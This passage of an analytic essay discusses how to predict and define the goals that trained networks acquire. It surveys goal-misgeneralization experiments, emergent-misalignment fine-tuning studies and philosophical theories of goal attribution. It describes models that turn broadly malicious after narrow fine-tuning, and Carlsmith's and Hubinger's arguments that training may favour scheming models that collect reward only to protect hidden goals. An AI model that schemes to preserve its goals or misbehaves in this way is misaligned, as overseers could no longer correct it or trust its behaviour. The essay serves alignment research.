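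An experimenter has to measure a goal's simplicity separately from the training outcome it is meant to predict, for example by using untrained networks or different tasks. If the measure is a count of how often complete training runs on the real levels produce that goal, it only restates the outcome.

*Simplicity-Bias Research Project*, a plan on a personal website, proposes a similar test for classifiers. Two features would predict the correct label equally well. The experimenter would estimate how complex each feature is to express in a logical language, then measure which one the network relies on. The project is at an early stage and reports no results.

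In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data in which several cues were equally useful, and the networks consistently relied on some cues, including colour, over others. Solutions that used the favoured cues were far more abundant in parameter space, and P(f) roughly measures this abundance. Scimeca and colleagues attribute it to the cues' low Kolmogorov complexity. This is the kind of agreement the proposal needs, although a classifier that relies on colour doesn't have a goal. The reliance on colour also fits the maze agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red line, but that is a single match between different networks on different tasks.

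### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might be easier because the network's inductive bias favours its features, or because it brings feedback more often. They say that moving right "appears to be easier" for the CoinRun agent to learn than pursuing the coin, but they didn't measure how simple either goal was for the network, before or after training. If the agent had pursued the coin instead, someone could have called that the simple goal because a coin is a small object that always looks the same.

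A simplicity measure would also have to explain the other experiments by Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved after training, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. To their surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy no longer fitted the training levels perfectly. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in only 2% of training levels made a large difference.

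This contrast suggests that an experimenter could use the measured difference in simplicity to predict when agents will switch goals, which is a more demanding test than predicting which goal wins. Suppose that going to the corner is 69 nats simpler than finding the cheese, and that each training level that separates the two goals adds 1 nat to the corner-seeker's loss. About 69 such levels would cancel the advantage. If agents switched only after 2,000, the measured difference would be far too small to explain their behaviour.

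A second check is whether an agent's goal changes during training as Bayes' rule predicts. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider a case in which a simple, misaligned solution wins while data are scarce, but a complex, aligned one fits the data better. They hypothesize that if gradient descent follows Bayes' rule here, the agent should pursue the simple proxy for a while and then switch to the intended goal. Testing copies of the agent saved at different stages of training would show whether it does.

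In a third experiment, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. "Collect keys" is hardly a shorter goal than "open chests". Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned it partly because keys gave it more frequent successes. The frequency of success depends on the levels as well as the network, so a measure of simplicity based on the network alone would not account for it.

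A single ranking of goals may not be enough to predict what the CoinRun agent learns, because its critic (which estimates future reward) learned a different proxy from its actor (which picks the moves). The critic gave its highest values at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. A prediction that the agent would learn to seek the wall would have been right only about the critic.

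The outcome needs careful measurement too. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it could be elsewhere, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than partial success in learning to seek the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps separate skill from goals by also scoring each policy on the proxy goal, which its training never used. If a policy fails at the intended goal but scores well on the proxy, its failure isn't just a lack of skill.

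### Broad misalignment as the cheaper solution

With language models, researchers did compare how simple two solutions were for the network. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning. A model trained on bad advice in one field could fit the training data by learning to give bad advice only in that field or by learning to misbehave everywhere.

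In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get a narrow solution, where the model gives bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalize any change in its answers outside medicine. With that penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They made three pairs of narrow and general solutions, one by training a single vector that is added to the model's activations, and the others by training a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

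They compared the solutions in two ways. For efficiency, they scaled each trained update up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller update. For stability, they mixed each update x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y.

At ε = 0.5, for example, x keeps about 87% of its weight. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as the noise increased. Soligo and colleagues also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and kept training them. These models became broadly misaligned.

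Ordinary training therefore produced the simpler solution. But Soligo and colleagues made both measurements on solutions they had already trained, when it was known which one ordinary training would find, so the result explains a known outcome rather than predicting a new one. The comparison may also be unfair to the narrow solution, because the penalty used to produce it could have limited how well it fit the medical data. A better search might find a simpler narrow solution.

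It is also unclear whether simplicity explains the result, since the general solution also fitted the data better. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested that this could be because a narrow model needs something like a gate that detects medical questions, and even occasional gate failures add a lot to its loss. Suppose a general model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105 nats. A narrow model gives it 0.95 when the gate opens, but only 0.001 in the 2% of cases when the gate stays shut. The loss in each of those cases is 6.9 nats, which raises the narrow model's average loss to 0.19. A reader objected that language models recognise medical questions very well, so the gate shouldn't fail often. The researcher offered the explanation as a possibility, and the post contains no experiment that tests it.

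Another result is harder to explain by how well a solution fits the training data. When Soligo and colleagues mixed the bad medical advice with good advice from other fields, the model still became broadly misaligned, even when only a sixth of the data was bad. Most of the examples were then evidence against misbehaving everywhere. Like the mice that kept going to the corner, the model seems to have learned a solution that its training data partly contradicted. But it might instead have learned to give good advice in those other fields while still misbehaving on the open-ended test questions, which would be neither the narrow solution nor the fully general one.

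Predicting this may also not have required the network's own terms. A second reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and that "be misaligned" is a shorter instruction than "be misaligned if the question is medical". On that view, comparing the two instructions in plain English gives the right ranking. But Soligo and colleagues say the breadth of the effect surprised them because people don't put insecure code and bad medical advice in the same class as praise for Hitler. The model apparently groups them together, and a measure taken from the model might have revealed this.

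An experimenter could turn the comparison into a forecast by measuring, on other data, how many trained parameters each solution needs. They would train one copy of the model to give bad legal advice only, and another to misbehave in every field. Both copies would see examples of the wanted behaviour inside and outside law. If the second copy needed fewer trained parameters, the experimenter would forecast that training on bad medical advice alone, with nothing to rule out either solution, will produce broad misalignment. A domain where the narrow solution needed fewer parameters would be the most informative, because the experimenter would forecast that broad misalignment does not appear there.

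### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did start from measurements of the model before fine-tuning. They recorded its internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and used it to calculate how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how evil its answers were. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with about −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning.

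Li and colleagues measured the distance in the model before the misalignment appeared, so their result is closer to a forecast than Soligo and colleagues' comparison, though still an imperfect one. They report the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after seeing the results, though the pattern held across many layers. They also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise that a forecast for a single prompt would face. With three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, so they left more room for an evil answer.

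Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activity on individual questions before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. They could account for 20–50% of the variation in those scores, a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.7. They point out that the earlier model can't be the whole explanation. If it were, fine-tuning it on different datasets would produce almost the same score on a given question, and it doesn't.

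Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, so that the same false claim appeared inside a function, and made similar changes to other datasets. Training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. A measure of simplicity that depends only on the model and the goal "misbehave everywhere" would be the same for both versions, so it could not have predicted the difference.

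There may not even be one general solution whose simplicity could be measured. Earlier work had reported that models misaligned by different datasets share a direction in activation space. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model's activations made the medical model more misaligned.

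Surface details can also distort a measure of how much training a behaviour takes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed enough to undo the misalignment, which would suggest that the model needs very little training to recover aligned behaviour. But most of this speed came from a difference in response length. When the lengths were made similar and the meaning preserved, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Counting examples in the first experiment would therefore have mostly measured how much training the model needs to change the length of its responses.

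These forecasts concern where a model will misbehave, not what goals it has. A model can give an evil answer to one prompt and a harmless answer to another without pursuing a goal in either. Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning swaps in an evil character. When they prompted a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, how evil its answers were showed no relation to distance.

### Measuring a learner's bias directly

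An experimenter could also skip descriptions and watch how a network generalises from a little data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an inductive bias probe, which starts from a hypothesis about which situations count as the same state. In a line of five positions, for instance, two sequences of moves that end at the same position lead to the same state. The experimenters give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences and record its predictions for others. They repeat this with many sets of labels. One score rises when the network gives the same predictions for sequences that lead to the same state, and a second rises when it gives different predictions for sequences that lead to different states.

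Vafa and colleagues report both scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, a transformer that always predicted a legal next move scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had mastered the task, so their different scores mean they had different biases about what to learn next. In Othello, networks often treated different boards as alike if those boards allowed the same legal moves.

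A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but when researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its answers followed no sensible law of gravity. Its answers for five sets of solar systems fit five different formulas. This is a reason for caution about the pointer picture, in which a goal adds little complexity because the network already has the concept. A network can predict its world very well without having the concept a person would expect its goal to point to.

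For goals, the states could be distances. A researcher could take an agent that can see and move but has not yet learned to seek anything, and show it a few corridors with the coin at the right-hand end. The researcher would give each distance a random label, such as 1 for three steps away and 0 for four. Because the coin is at the end, the labels fit the distance to either one. The researcher would then move the coin and see which distance the agent's answers match. If the answers match the distance to the coin in 80 of 100 copies of the agent, the forecast is that reward training in ordinary corridors will produce an agent that seeks the coin. But this tests which concept the agent uses to learn the labels, and a concept that is easy to use that way may still be hard to turn into a motive.

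With this method, someone has to think of the candidate goals, such as the coin and the right-hand end, in advance. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, let a second network, the meta-learner, find the candidates. The meta-learner labels a set of inputs. The learner under study trains on about 30 of them and predicts the rest, and its errors are used to adjust the meta-learner. After many rounds, the meta-learner finds a labelling that the learner generalises easily. An extra loss term prevents the trivial solution of giving every input the same label.

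The method found the correct bias for learners whose bias is already known from theory, such as linear regression. Dorrell and colleagues then applied it to a model of the circuit that fruit flies use to judge smells. The model had five inputs, and each hidden neuron connected to two of them. When the wiring favoured one input, the easiest rule depended on that input alone. A variant of the method finds rules that one learner generalises well and another does not, which could show how changing the activation function alters the goals an agent tends to learn.

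In the corridor, the meta-learner would assign a correct move to each situation, and the experimenter would check whether the easiest rule tracks the coin, the end of the corridor or something else. The method's main advantage is that it could find a rule nobody had considered, but its main difficulty is working out what that rule is, since Dorrell and colleagues admit that arbitrary functions are hard to interpret. The method also assumes that the learner is given correct answers, but an agent trained by reward has to find them.

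A less direct option is to measure how much a network's representations help with a task. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) did this for language with a Bayesian method in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*. They found that for some tasks the older fastText word representations can offer a better inductive bias than BERT, a much larger network. Before any reward training, an experimenter could similarly compare how much a network's representations help with answering "where is the coin?" and "where is the end?"

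### The hydrogen prediction and its rivals

If a simplicity measure predicted goals well, it might also predict some very strange ones, such as the hydrogen goal that Carlsmith imagines in a model trained on gold coins. His prediction assumes that training selects strongly for simple goals, whatever path it takes, and that this favours models that scheme, because they can have simpler goals than other models can.

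None of the experiments above tests this. A corridor agent that wanted only hydrogen would have no reason to approach the coin, so it would earn little reward and training would change it. The goals that Langosco and colleagues' agents learned were all correlated with reward during training. An agent that wanted hydrogen could keep that goal through training only if it understood its situation well enough to collect coins to protect the goal.

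Carlsmith notes that the prediction fits badly with human evolution, which people often compare to AI training. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and what humans want, such as food and love, is obviously related to it. He adds that evolution probably depends on its path, so the comparison can't settle what would happen if training didn't depend on its path. He also gives a reason why a bias towards simplicity might not extend to goals. Simple predictions often succeed because the world has simple patterns, which may be why learners that favour them work well. But unless there are objectively correct goals, there is no true answer that a simple goal is more likely to match.

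One rival explanation to simplicity is salience, a goal's prominence in training. Carlsmith observes that people find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered to their ancestors. Salience might work by making a goal simpler for the network, in which case a measurement taken before training would be out of date by the end. Suppose an agent initially needs 16 trained parameters to seek coins and 4 to seek lamps, then trains on coins that always have a lamp beside them. If it ends up seeking coins, the first measurement led to the wrong prediction. Measuring again halfway through would help to explain why. If seeking coins then took only 2 parameters, training had made that goal simpler, but if it still took 16, something other than simplicity determined the outcome. Carlsmith points out that salience would also favour the intended goal and reward itself,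 since both are prominent throughout training.

Evidence from fine-tuning leans against the other rival explanation, that the goals a model ends up with depend on the path of training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, and found no run with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. Soligo and colleagues' narrowly misaligned models became broadly misaligned once the penalty was removed, and adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. In these cases the final solution depended more on what the training rewarded than on where it began. But changing the learning rate is a mild test of path dependence, and reversing the order of the training levels would be a stronger one.

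Hubinger, whose argument for deceptive models relies on simplicity, has said that nearly all his hope for the inductive biases of neural networks comes from their being unlike a true simplicity prior. If he is right, the length of a goal in Python is a poor guide to whether a network will learn it, and the shortest long-term goal on a universal machine tells us little about which goals to worry about. A network-relative measure would avoid that mistake, but a goal unrelated to the network's task could still happen to be very simple for that network. Finding out would require ranking the goals a capable model could adopt before anyone trains it to pursue one. No experiment described here has done that, even for the coin and the right-hand end.

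## Why the network's own language should have authority over what it wants

We can use a measure of simplicity to predict which goal training will produce, or as a standard that partly defines which goal the network has. The network's goal doesn't depend on the prediction, so the prediction can be wrong. The standard can't be wrong in that way, just as the rules of chess can't be wrong about what counts as checkmate.

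Forecasting goals accurately doesn't make a measure the standard for what those goals are. Suppose the measure picks the right goal for ten agents out of ten. To score those forecasts, the experimenter had to use some other test, such as moving the coin, to find out what each agent was pursuing, and that test settled the goal. Where no such test exists, as with two readings of one function, the measure has no track record. Trusting it there because it was reliable elsewhere assumes that the agent has a goal for the measure to detect, which still treats the measure as a forecast.

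Simple theories often succeed because the world is orderly, but that doesn't justify favouring simple goals either, since, as Carlsmith puts it, there are no "true goals" for a learner to model. He compares a training process that favours simple goals to a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but still prefers a simpler morality because simpler theories tend to be right about other things. An interpreter is in a different position, since the network's goal may be a fact to discover. But simple answers would tend to be right only if training tends to produce simple goals, and the orderliness of the world gives little reason to expect that.

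### Two agents that always act alike

A hypothetical example shows why using the measure as a standard matters. In any corridor, the place closest to the right end is also farthest from the left end. An agent that seeks the right end and an agent that flees the left end would therefore make the same moves in every possible corridor.

Suppose the first agent's network has learned a feature for the agent's distance from the right-hand end of the corridor, and the second agent's network has learned one for distance from the left-hand end. Each network also has a feature for the corridor's length, so it can compute the other distance by subtraction. With dictionaries of 65,536 features, naming one feature takes 16 bits and naming two takes 31.

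| Goal | Bits in the first network | Bits in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Get close to the right-hand end | 16 | 31 |
| Get far from the left-hand end | 31 | 16 |

By this measure, the first agent is trying to reach the right-hand end of the corridor, and the second is trying to get away from the left-hand end. Observing the agents in corridors could never show that this is wrong, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help them. Lifting them out of the corridor would give the second agent what it wants but put the first agent's goal out of reach.

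### If behaviour settles the matter

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) treats wants as patterns in behaviour and asks when a pattern is real. He uses pictures of five black bars separated by white blocks, drawn in ten rows of ninety dots, with some dots wrong. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "bars" and a list of the wrong dots can take fewer. By my arithmetic, the list takes about 70 bits if 9 dots are wrong and about 725 if 225 are. If half the dots are wrong, this method saves almost nothing and the bars are no longer visible. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description.

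Two different patterns can pass this test on the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well and treat their mistakes as noise, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks that if each is right in some of these disagreements and neither can learn from his mistakes, no deeper fact makes one interpretation correct, and the choice is "up to the observer".

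The corridor agents are an easier case for this view, because both readings predict every move. Dennett describes a similar case in which two people agree exactly about what a device will do but interpret it as different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says the question of which machine it really is has no answer. On this view, an interpreter may use the network's language for convenience, but someone who prefers the opposite reading is not mistaken, and there is no fact about the agents' goals that a person who wants to help them could get wrong.

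Dennett's test also requires choosing a language. He considers a scheme that gives each picture a name, and objects that a general scheme would need names for all possible 900-dot pictures, so each name would take 900 bits. This rules out a scheme that names only a few chosen pictures, but not Müller's machine, which can print every string and still gives one of them a one-digit code. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern in full, a short program can compute the interpretation. This is a stronger kind of realism than Dennett's, but the program's length still depends on the programming language. In the corridor case, a program that reads one distance directly is hardly shorter than one that subtracts.

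### If the world settles it

David Lewis agreed that behaviour leaves too much open. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he describes an interpretation as a pair of functions. One gives the probability that the subject assigns to each possible world, and the other gives how much the subject values that world. He then shows how to turn a sensible interpretation into a perverse one.

Suppose a woman would see and do exactly the same things in two possible worlds, but everything she never observes is pleasant in one and horrible in the other. A sensible interpretation of her beliefs and values might give the pleasant world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the horrible world a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. Swapping the numbers between the worlds gives a second interpretation, in which she expects hidden horrors and approves of them. The expected value is 9 in both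 interpretations, so they predict the same behaviour.

Lewis excludes the perverse interpretation by requiring that beliefs and desires be reasonable for someone who has lived that life. Part of this requirement is a preference for contents that involve natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. This preference favors a desire for long life over a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for life lasting an even number of weeks. People can have such odd desires, but we need a positive reason to attribute them, whereas we attribute the more natural desire by default.

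Lewis clearly treats naturalness as a standard. He thinks it is part of what makes something the content of a desire, so he denies that people just happen to want natural things. But he also denies that minds make properties natural by taking an interest in them, and he says that the constraint concerns the content, "not the thinker". Using a network's features to determine which properties count as natural would come close to the mistake he warns against. The distances to the two ends of the corridor seem equally natural, so for Lewis the agents could have different goals only if their internal states played different causal roles, and the 15-bit gaps in the table would be irrelevant.

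Lewis's alternative is hard to apply. Williams (2011) explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which he expected fundamental physics to identify. Williams admits he has no idea what such a definition would be for shoes, string or sealing wax, and a coin seems no easier to define.

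Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, relies on rationality instead. On this theory, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational, and facts about which beliefs and actions are justified are among the theory's basic facts. Pautz, in a review of the book, gives the example of Sally, who dodges a rock. We could say that she wants the rock to hit her, believes it is moving away, and thinks that dodging will magically bring it back. This explains her movement, but it attributes gross irrationality to her for no reason.

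The same test requires no measure of length, and it counts against the reading that a corridor agent wants to avoid the right-hand end and always fails. But it doesn't distinguish seeking the right-hand end from fleeing the left-hand end, because the agents do both competently. For the test to distinguish them, one desire would have to be more reasonable than the other. Pautz suggests that felt pain could make Sally's desire to avoid the rock reasonable, and Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, adds the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience to the facts that fix desires. But a corridor agent may feel nothing. Williams also concedes that interpreting an alien mind would require an account of alien rationality, which nobody has yet.

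### If the subject supplies the language

The closest philosophical precedent for the network-relative proposal is Williams's theory of public language, as Pautz describes it. It holds that the words people speak get their meanings from the simplest theory that fits how people use them. Lewis measured simplicity in the vocabulary of fundamental reality, but Williams measures it in the basic terms of the speaker's inner language of thought. Pautz asks how the measure would work for someone with a public language but no inner one. A network whose features change with the autoencoder's random seed raises a similar question.

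Williams uses this measure for the meanings of words, and extending it to desires risks being circular. To use features as the words of a language, an interpreter must already know what they stand for, which is part of what interpretation was supposed to discover. The interpreter could avoid this by settling the meanings of perceptual features before asking about goals. For Williams, the metal strip in a thermostat represents a temperature because its function is to bend in response to that temperature. A feature for the distance to the right-hand end could get its meaning in a similar way. It's less clear how this would work for a feature such as "nearly finished".

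Williams considers measuring naturalness by the length of a definition in English, but objects that nothing favours English over French. If the French word "vert" covers slightly bluer shades than "green", a standard based on English would wrongly interpret "vert" as meaning green. It would also fail for aliens who refer to things that English has no words for. Measuring length in each subject's own language avoids these problems.

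The remaining objection is that the standard is just a list, on which a property counts if it is feature 1, or feature 2, and so on up to 65,536. Williams thinks such a list is objectionable if the notion it defines has to explain something, and goals are supposed to explain what agents do. A defender can answer that the items have in common that the network uses them. That answer requires evidence of use, which a dictionary's ability to reconstruct the network's activity doesn't provide.

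Even if the network's vocabulary has authority over what it wants, the length of a goal in that vocabulary may not. An agent that can't distinguish coins from walls can't want one rather than the other, so its vocabulary limits which goals we can sensibly attribute to it. But this is no reason to choose the shortest goal it can express. If a woman wants to see her grandmother's village before a new dam floods it, her goal takes a sentence to state, but we wouldn't conclude from its length that she wants something simpler.

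Lewis's idea of winning by default suggests a smaller role for length, in which the shorter goal wins only if nothing positive supports the longer one. That would give the corridor agents different goals. However, we would still need a reason to measure length in the network's features rather than in Lewis's natural properties. The argument about vocabulary doesn't provide one, because both networks can express both goals.

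### If the mechanism settles it

A realist about mechanisms holds that an agent's goal is whatever internal structure drives its choices, and that simplicity is only evidence about that structure. Dennett describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor as holding a view of this kind about people, in which beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain.

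A realist can test the corridor agents by intervening on their features. Suppose an experimenter sets the first network's right-hand-end feature to zero while the agent is halfway along the corridor. If the agent stops as though it had arrived, that is good evidence that the feature drives its choices. The second agent might stop only when the experimenter sets its left-hand-end feature to the corridor's length. The agents would then respond differently to these interventions despite acting alike in every corridor, and a realist could accept that they have different goals.

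But the table would not determine this result. The first network might use its right-hand-end feature only to predict when the level will finish, and steer by its distance from the left-hand end, which it computes by subtraction. The realist would then go by the mechanism and say that the network is fleeing the left-hand end, even though that goal is longer in the network's language.

Philosophers have long discussed a more extreme case of identical behaviour called Blockhead, an imaginary machine that responds to everything as a particular person would but finds each response in a giant look-up table. Pautz reports that Williams denies Blockhead beliefs by assigning contents to separate internal states, not directly to the whole subject. This lets systems with the same behaviour want different things, but Pautz argues that it rules out too much. On Williams's view, a conscious person whose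 brain worked as one interconnected network, with no separate state for each belief, would have no beliefs or desires either. The view might also imply that a network whose motives are spread through its weights has no goals.

Pautz also imagines that a pebble once triggers the state that normally signals a lion, and that this state makes Sally reach for the pebble. The theory implies that she briefly believes a lion is present, which seems wrong. If a glitch activated an agent's right-hand-end feature, a theory of this kind might similarly attribute to the agent a momentary desire that nothing else about it supports.

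*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) offers a broader framework for reading mechanisms. Lewis asked how to derive a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about them, while the philosopher Donald Davidson allowed only facts about behaviour. Chalmers suggests starting from computational facts, which for a neural network include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's most relevant goals, judgements and other attitudes as they change.

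Such a log needs more than a list of active features. Chalmers points out that a system with active concepts for "kill" and "humans" could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or something the system is merely supposing.

Some tools can recover whole propositions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activity, another to find countries, and a third to detect which names and countries belong together. Together, the probes produced statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". However, he notes that research of this kind has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

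The structures that researchers find can also be less consistent than the beliefs they seem to represent. In another experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A realist looking for the structure behind a goal might likewise find one that guides behavior in some situations but not others.

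### If attributing a goal is a choice

In his post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong rejects the assumption that there is a fact about what an agent prefers. He thinks that when we say an agent has certain preferences, we adopt a stance towards it for some purpose. Dennett's intentional stance is for predicting behaviour, but someone who wants to satisfy an agent's preferences needs a different stance, and good predictions don't determine which. Armstrong imagines an AI that predicts people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that "it would not be wrong."

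He explains that one interpretation of people nevertheless feels natural because evolution gave us machinery for empathy, which makes some descriptions easy. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple account of lightning, although it is far more complex than electromagnetism for anyone without that machinery. The network's own language may similarly make some goals easy to describe because the network already has certain features, but this alone doesn't make those descriptions true.

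A commenter objected that people plainly do have preferences, and that anyone who denied that the commenter preferred a happy life to one of pure agony would be factually wrong. The commenter compared preferences to temperature. We can choose a scale that gives larger numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, but the choice doesn't change which things are hotter. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would still not find one specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough that we have preferences in a subjective sense, partly defined by our own empathy and reflection.

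His reply suggests the best argument for giving the network's language authority. If we want to serve people by their own standards, we have a reason to start from the way they understand themselves. Someone who wants to serve a network by its own standards would have a similar reason to start from the distinctions it makes, and might conclude that the two corridor agents want different things. Someone who only wants to predict or restrain the agents would have no such reason. The authority would come from a moral decision about how to treat the network. The network's features can't justify that decision, and Armstrong's view requires the interpreter to state and defend it.

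The purpose may also affect which relation we call "wanting". Gamester and Williams examine an argument that theories of language use reference, rather than another relation that would give the same truth conditions, because of our interests and not the subject matter. A parallel argument about goals would say that a network can have several definite relations to an outcome, and that our interests determine which one we call "wanting".

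### Verdicts people can't read

Suppose that, according to the measure, an agent wants to keep feature 41,207 low, but nobody knows what that feature represents. Dennett allows for real patterns that we can't see, and Chalmers says that a thought log may need new notation for propositions that no human sentence expresses. But Chalmers also defines interpretability as explaining what a system does in terms a human can understand, so by his definition this result isn't yet an interpretation.

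Describing the agent's goal as minimizing a feature could still be useful, even if no one has a word for what the feature represents. Engineers could calculate the feature's value for each outcome the agent could bring about, and predict that the agent will choose the one with the lowest value. They could also check whether further training had made the agent pursue a different feature.

Deciding whether the goal is acceptable is harder, because people have to compare it with things they care about. They could collect situations in which the feature is low and look for what those situations share. Suppose "the door is open" matches the feature in 98% of the situations they examine. Dennett points out that we often reasonably prefer a simple description with some errors to an accurate one that is hard to use. The door description may be good enough to predict what the agent will do on an ordinary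 day.

An approximate translation is riskier as an account of what the agent wants. An agent that searches widely for ways to keep the feature low may find situations where the feature is low and the door is shut. An agent with more options is more likely to find one, so the translation could become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable.
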